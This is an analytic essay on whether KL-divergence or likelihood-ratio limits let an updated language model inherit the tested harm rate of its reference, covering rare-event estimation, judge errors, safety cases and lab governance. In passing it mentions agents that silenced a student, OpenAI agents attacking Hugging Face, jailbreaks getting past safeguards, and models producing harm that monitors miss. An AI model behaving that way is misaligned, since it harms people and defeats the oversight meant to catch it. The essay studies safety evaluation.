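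These estimates are unbiased, but a single estimate isn't guaranteed to be close to the true rate. Suppose that in every 10 million responses, the original model gives one harmful response in English and nine in French, while the unsafe variant gives many in English but only one in French. Almost every run of 1,000 samples from the variant will miss the French cases and give an estimate ten times too low. About one run in 10,000 will include a French case and give an estimate thousands of times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but a developer who does only one run will probably underestimate the harm rate.

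Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method trains the unsafe variant by adjusting the original model's parameters. It penalises divergence from the original, and increases the penalty when the sample weights become too uneven. It needs a training signal that points towards the harm, but not examples of it. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For one group of events, which concerned the tokens that appear in the output and had probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting training.

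With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, estimates for events with probabilities below one in 10 million were off by at most about a factor of 16 in 95% of runs, averaged over the events. The KL bound can tolerate an error this large. If p is 16 in a million instead of one in a million, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows q to reach 0.25% instead of 0.16%. However, these events were easy to verify, and the variant may have more difficulty covering a harm defined by its meaning.

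Liu and colleagues estimate the harm rate without an unsafe variant. They start many responses from the original model, pause at intervals, and sort the unfinished texts by how likely each seems to lead to harm. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted texts look dangerous. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those 4 and 50 drawn from the other 96. It would weight each dangerous copy at 0.08% and each of the others at 1.92%, so the totals stay at 4% and 96%. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses. Poor sorting doesn't bias this estimate, but it leaves it at least as noisy as plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation.

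Another approach blends the scores that the tested model and an unsafe variant give to each possible next token, measures how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolates to the tested model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as the blend approached the tested model. Extending that line identified which requests the model sometimes complied with as accurately as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. The estimate depends on the trend staying linear beyond the measured blends, and it can entirely miss harm that the tested model causes in a way the variant doesn't share.

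Only the guided search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a certain result, which is a lower bound. For a request about making an explosive, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens proved that Llama 3.2 3B gives a listed ingredient with a probability of at least 6 × 10⁻⁷ at a temperature of 0.8. Plain sampling with the same budget found no such response and gave an upper limit of 4.9%. The true probability could be anywhere between the two, a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The test counted a response as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names, so the proof does not show that the response would be dangerous.

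Most of these estimates also cover only one prompt at a time, and a small change in wording can change the estimate by many orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request with probability 5 × 10⁻¹². For a rewording with essentially the same meaning, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³. They used estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict, fairly accurately, the worst case among the other 70%, but this works only if future requests resemble the tested ones.

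### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read millions of responses, so a classifier or another language model usually decides which are harmful. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the rate that such a judge reports and the true rate:

reported rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate.

If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 and only one response in a million is actually harmful, about 1,000 of every 1,001 flags are false. Correcting for this by subtracting the false positive rate requires knowing that rate to within about one in a million, which would take around a billion labelled harmless responses.

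The correction can also estimate a harm rate as zero when it isn't. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within their authorised limits, uses a similar formula because its judge flagged too many violations. The formula subtracts the expected false positives and limits the result to between 0 and 1. So if a developer slightly overestimates the false positive rate, the estimated rate of a rare harm becomes exactly zero. *ScopeBench* treats the corrected figures only as a check on its main results.

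People can find false positives by reading the flagged responses, which would number about 3,000 in a test of three million. Missed harms are worse because nobody reviews them. If the judge catches only half of all harmful responses, three million responses without a flag support a limit of two in a million instead of one. The test supports no limit for kinds of harm that the judge never recognises. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection.

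Importance sampling is especially sensitive to false positives. An ordinary harmless response may be about equally likely under the original model and its unsafe variant, so it has a weight near 1. Wrongly flagging one such response in a sample of 1,000 raises the estimate by 0.001, a thousand times the rate the developer wants to measure.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that an LLM judge can agree closely with human raters and still lead to many false findings. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human labels also contain errors, so developers who treat them as the truth are measuring only agreement with the labeller.

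### Testing the adapted model directly

All the methods for estimating p also work on the adapted model, where they estimate q without K. This usually gives a better result for less work. The table compares the KL bound, assuming p is known to be one in a million, with the number of harmless responses from the adapted model that would support the same limit at 95% confidence.

| KL divergence K (nats) | Largest q | Harmless responses needed for the same limit |
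|---|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 250 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 30 |
| 10 | 76% | 3 |

Establishing the reference's harm rate p by plain sampling takes three million responses, and the developer must also establish the divergence K. If K is 1 nat, the resulting limit on the adapted model's harm rate is the same as the limit from sampling 30 responses from that model and finding none harmful. Direct testing makes the KL bound unnecessary for a finished model with a known mix of prompts and a clear definition of harm.

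The bound is more useful when the model keeps changing, because every update makes the previous test out of date. For a model that updates hourly, testing 1,900 responses after each update takes 45,600 tests a day, which is manageable. Supporting a limit of 10 harmful responses in a million after every update would take 7.2 million tests a day, several times the traffic of a service with a million daily responses. Capping the KL divergence from the original reference at 0.000014 nats would provide that limit without repeated tests, but it would leave the model almost no room to learn.

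A hard budget K that applies to every prompt also covers prompts that no test includes. Measuring K requires no judge, but measuring p does, and p has to be the reference's harm rate on those untested prompts. The inequality still holds for a harm that nobody has thought of, but the value of p is unknown.

If a developer collects only harmful responses from the reference, the average of their likelihood ratios, π/π0, is an unbiased estimate of q/p. With a few hundred such responses, the developer could detect that a familiar harm has become ten times as likely, even when K is too small to measure reliably. This estimate again suffers from under-coverage, because the collection will probably contain no example of a harm that the adapted model causes in a way the reference almost never does.

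## Divergence bounds in a safety case

A developer who keeps training a model after testing it needs a reason to still trust the earlier test results. The developer can give that reason in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

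*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a combination of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this assistant gives working instructions for explosives in fewer than one response in 100,000". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Three million harmless test responses support a claim about the harmful-response rate p, but only through a statistical argument that assumes the test prompts resemble real ones.

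After further training, the earlier test results still hold for the previous version of the model, but that version is no longer in use. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. They add that many organisations build on a language model owned by another company, which can update it without notice.

Repeating the whole safety case process after each update is rarely practical. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a single round of review.

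DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this boundary is informal and has no measurable criterion, so the case could weaken without anyone noticing. They also point out that DeepMind would spend those months deliberately improving abilities that the case relies on the model lacking, such as planning and situational awareness.

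### The inheritance argument

A KL limit seems to offer a way for an adapted model to inherit the safety of its reference. The argument has five premises.

1. In the stated use, the reference's harm rate is at most p.
2. On the same inputs, the adapted model's KL divergence from the reference is at most K.
3. The developer enforces this limit for every update.
4. By the bound on a single event, kl(q‖p) ≤ K, the adapted model's harm rate is therefore at most q.
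5. A harm rate of q is acceptable in the stated use.

If all five are true, the adapted model is acceptably safe with respect to that harm. This would improve on arguing by analogy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a developer who infers that a diagnostic tool is safe because hospitals have used a similar system for two years. They warn that such analogies weaken as the systems diverge. With the inheritance argument, the developer measures that divergence and relies on a theorem instead of a judgement about similarity.

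No published safety case appears to have used a divergence premise. DeepMind's relies on tests of stealth and situational awareness. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines a hypothetical case for an AI assistant with refusal training, filters and account bans. The developer retrains the assistant and the filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), but no claim in the outline limits how far the assistant may move from the version that the red team tested. Prinster and colleagues provide mathematics that could support a divergence premise, but they present it as a method for safe exploration and do not build a safety case on it.

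### A harm rate for the stated use

A value for p means little until someone has defined the system, its use and the harm. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A harm rate measured on researchers' requests would be poor evidence of the rate on requests from engineers who maintain Android. The safety case didn't define severe harm either, so the reviewers used their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

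Harmful outputs can also look ordinary. The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and an erroneous software deployment at Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. If a model wrote a file that caused a failure like these, a judge reading the output could easily pass it, and the developer would underestimate p.

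A developer can reply by choosing a cautious definition, such as one that covers any configuration change that fails in a realistic copy of the live system, and by assuming a higher p than the one estimated from tests. Some error of this kind is acceptable under the KL bound when the budget is loose.

That tolerance disappears when the developer wants a strong guarantee, such as that q stays below ten in a million. If p is really ten in a million, the reference model is already at the limit and the adapted model has no room to change.

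### Inputs that change with the surroundings

The divergence limit covers changes to the model, but a harm rate also depends on what surrounds the model. Lee and colleagues list prompting strategies, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and the way people work with the system. If a company gives its assistant access to customers' email accounts, the assistant may start to leak private messages even though its parameters are unchanged. The divergence is zero in this case, and the reference model would leak just as many messages if it had the same access.

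A hard budget for every possible input keeps K valid when the prompts or tools change, but it does not keep p valid. The developer therefore has to treat a new tool or group of users as a new use and test the reference model again under those conditions. The old test results can stay in the safety case only for the old use.

A company that builds on someone else's model may also be unable to calculate the divergence itself. The calculation requires both versions' probabilities for the same text, and the company may not have access to the full probabilities or the old version. In practice, the inheritance argument would need work from both parties, because the model's provider would have to calculate K and the company would have to establish p for its own customers.

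### A limit that holds after every update

The effect of enforcing the limit on every update depends on which model serves as the reference. Suppose a developer updates an assistant daily, as in the example by Clymer and colleagues, and p starts at one in a million. If each updated model must stay within 0.000014 nats of the original reference, q can't exceed ten in a million, however many updates there are.

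If the developer instead measures each day's divergence from the previous day's model, the limit after 30 days is about 0.6%, or about 600 times the intended limit. A likelihood-ratio cap of 10 per day fails faster, and after six days it no longer rules out any harm rate.

Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for systems that change, in which the developer claims that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with a formal procedure for making and reversing changes, a comparison with the earlier version or another system, safety indicators that stay within limits declared beforehand, and an audit trail.

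Comparing each version only with the previous one has the same flaw as a moving reference. Suppose a harm occurs in 1% of responses and each update multiplies that rate by 1.1. In a test of 10,000 responses, the first update raises the expected count from 100 to 110, which is well within chance variation. After 30 such updates, the rate is 17%. A comparison with the originally tested version would reveal the change long before then.

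Even a correctly defined KL limit can fail if someone replaces the reference file, runs the check on the wrong version, or overrides a failed check to meet a deadline. Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests alone can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm, and that developers also need evidence about their processes and organisation. For a KL limit, this evidence could include software that blocks an update when the check fails and a record of who can change the threshold. Providing it is demanding but achievable, because these are ordinary engineering controls.

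### From one in a million to one in 100,000

The step from p and K to q is a theorem. The objection is that K must be very small for the bound to support a useful claim.

Suppose a service's reference model has a tested harm rate of at most one in a million, and the developer wants to claim that the adapted model's rate stays below one in 100,000. To support this tenfold margin, the KL divergence over a whole response must be limited to about 0.000014 nats.

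Divergences from experiments described earlier are far larger.

| Change to a model | KL divergence (nats per response) | Multiple of the 0.000014-nat budget |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, with a KL term | at least 0.03 | over 2,000 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat after six steps on harmful examples | at least 3.3 | 235,000 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews | 6.76 | 480,000 |
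| Budgets for the agents that silenced a student | 10 and 20 | 710,000 and 1.4 million |

The Qwen and Llama figures are lower limits inferred from changes in behaviour on particular kinds of prompt. None of the four figures comes from the commercial training of a frontier model. But useful training is very unlikely to leave a model 2,000 times closer to its reference than the closest example in the table.

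A cap on the likelihood ratio supports the same claim without requiring such a small KL divergence. If no complete response can become more than ten times as likely as under the reference, then no set of responses can either, so a harm with probability one in a million under the reference stays at or below one in 100,000. A model under this cap can have a KL divergence of up to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its reference, which is about 164,000 times the limit needed to get the same guarantee from KL divergence alone.

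The cap has drawbacks. It applies to good responses as well as bad ones, so if the reference solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the adapted model can't solve it in more than 20%. The cap must also cover the whole response, so if a developer divides it equally among 500 tokens, no token's probability can rise by more than about 0.46% relative to the reference. And the developer has to enforce the cap while the model generates text, for instance by rejecting some of its responses, because testing a sample of responses can't show that none exceeds it.

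The cap is more sensitive than the KL budget to an error in p. If the reference's true harm rate is two in a million instead of one, the cap allows 20 in a million, while the budget of 0.000014 nats allows about 13.

Prinster and colleagues estimate each candidate's risk from reference responses, reweighted by likelihood ratio, instead of fixing p beforehand. They then select a cap that meets the risk level chosen by the user. The estimate includes an allowance for the next, unseen response, so certifying a risk of one in 100,000 takes at least about 100,000 reference responses, even if all of them are harmless. Their guarantee also averages over the possible sets of test responses, so an unlucky set can lead to a cap that is too loose.

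### Whether that rate is acceptable

In a service that gives a million responses a day, a harmful response rate of at most one in 100,000 means up to ten harmful responses daily. This might be acceptable if the harm is an insult, but not if each response gives someone a working plan for an attack on a power grid.

Barrett and colleagues judge how much rigour a safety case needs from the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and their ability to control it. They found that DeepMind's safety case set no quantitative target for reducing risk, so there was no way to determine how good the evidence had to be. A divergence bound gives a limit on the rate of an event but doesn't supply such a target, and the developer must still show how often that event leads to injury, loss or death.

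Clymer and colleagues show one way to make that connection. Their main claim is about the expected amount of large-scale harm. A hypothetical developer measures how long red-team members take to get past the safeguards. A separate model then estimates how many people would persist that long and succeed in causing harm, and compares the result with the risk if the assistant were unavailable.

A ratio cap also bounds expected harm. If every response is at most ten times as likely as under the reference model, expected harm is at most ten times the reference's, however much worse some responses are than others. A KL limit gives no such guarantee when harm is heavy-tailed.

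The developer could argue that regulators have already accepted the reference, so a model close to it should be acceptable too. But a tenfold increase in the harm rate is hard to describe as "no worse". The argument is stronger if the reference is safer than the use requires. If the use requires a harm rate below one in 100,000 and the reference achieves one in a million, the developer can train the model further as long as the rate rises less than tenfold.

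### Where a divergence limit still helps

A KL limit is most useful as direct evidence when the unwanted event is common. Lee and colleagues describe a government system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score tenders. In their trial, inconsistency between the AI and the human reviewer averaged 2.8%, against an acceptance limit of 5%. If a later version's KL divergence from the tested one stayed within 0.0072 nats per assessment, the average could not exceed 5%, provided the tenders and the human reviewers' judgements did not change. This KL limit is still small, but it is about 500 times larger than the one for the one-in-100,000 claim, and a light update might satisfy it.

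The divergence can also be used to trigger retesting. Barrett and colleagues recommend that an AI safety case state which events require a new assessment, how the developer will collect operational data, and which measurable conditions would invalidate the case. A divergence threshold is more specific than "immediate successors", and software can check it after every update.

For example, a developer might keep a fixed set of dangerous requests and retest the model whenever its average divergence from the reference on that set reaches 0.01 nats. If the reference complies with 1% of the requests, the adapted model can comply with at most 2.7% of them before it is retested. The set must be separate from ordinary prompts, since averaging over all prompts would dilute the change. A developer shouldn't treat divergence below the threshold as evidence about one-in-a-million harms. Some harmless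 changes will also reach the threshold, but they will only lead to an unnecessary retest.

A developer can also use a divergence limit to restrict change between full tests. Each fully tested version becomes the new reference, and its harm rate p is measured in that test. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer forecasts risk a month ahead and promises to correct the deployment within that month if the risk approaches the threshold. About 30 retrained versions of the assistant could appear in that time. Limiting their divergence from the tested version, measured on dangerous requests, could support the assumption that retraining has not greatly weakened the assistant's tendency to refuse. The limit would not help against new jailbreaks, because they change the inputs.

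KL anchoring can be one of several safeguards, though developers should be careful when combining its bound with the others. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the reference's harmful responses, and the adapted model has a KL budget of 0.01 nats. The bound limits all harmful responses to about 1,570 in a million. Developers can't take 1% of that and conclude that at most 16 in a million escape the monitor, because the 99% catch rate applies to the reference's harmful responses, and the monitor may miss a larger share of the adapted model's.

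This conclusion doesn't follow, since a harmful response that escapes the monitor is a separate event, with a probability of one in 100 million under the reference. At K = 0.01 nats, that probability can rise to about 955 in a million, because further training may favour the kinds of harm that the monitor misses. The correct limit is about 60 times higher than the one given above. With a ratio cap of 10, the probability of undetected harm can't exceed one in 10 million, so the monitor's benefit on the reference carries over to the adapted model.

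### How regulators and laboratories handle change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for medical devices whose AI software will change after approval. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

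The FDA's change control plans specify which modifications are allowed and require the manufacturer to test them. The inheritance argument instead relies on a KL limit, which permits any modification within a certain distance, including ones that nobody foresaw. A manufacturer could add a divergence threshold to the checks in its plan, but the performance tests would still provide most of the evidence. Those tests are easier for a device with a narrow purpose, such as finding signs of one disease in scans, than for a general assistant.

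OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has released and some that it uses internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The triggers for revision depend on a model's capabilities and integrations. A divergence threshold could add a warning that the model's outputs have changed in some other way.

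In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

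The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would remove exploitable tasks from the training data, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. An alert could automatically pause a training run. The list does not include a limit on divergence from a tested model. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, whereas the inheritance argument is mainly about models in use.

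Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run in August because it had insufficient evidence of alignment. It tested smaller runs and gathered more evidence in the meantime. Staff were also expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false. In both cases the reason for stopping was the model's possible capabilities or observed actions, and the article does not mention its distance from an earlier model as a factor.

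According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases as an internal process and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

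A KL limit fits the later stages of this process better than the training run. A frontier run is meant to give a model new abilities, which require so much divergence that a budget of 0.000014 nats would stop the run almost immediately. A useful limit is more practical for small updates to a released model, such as tone corrections or fixes for a particular jailbreak, and the developer already has a tested version to use as the reference.
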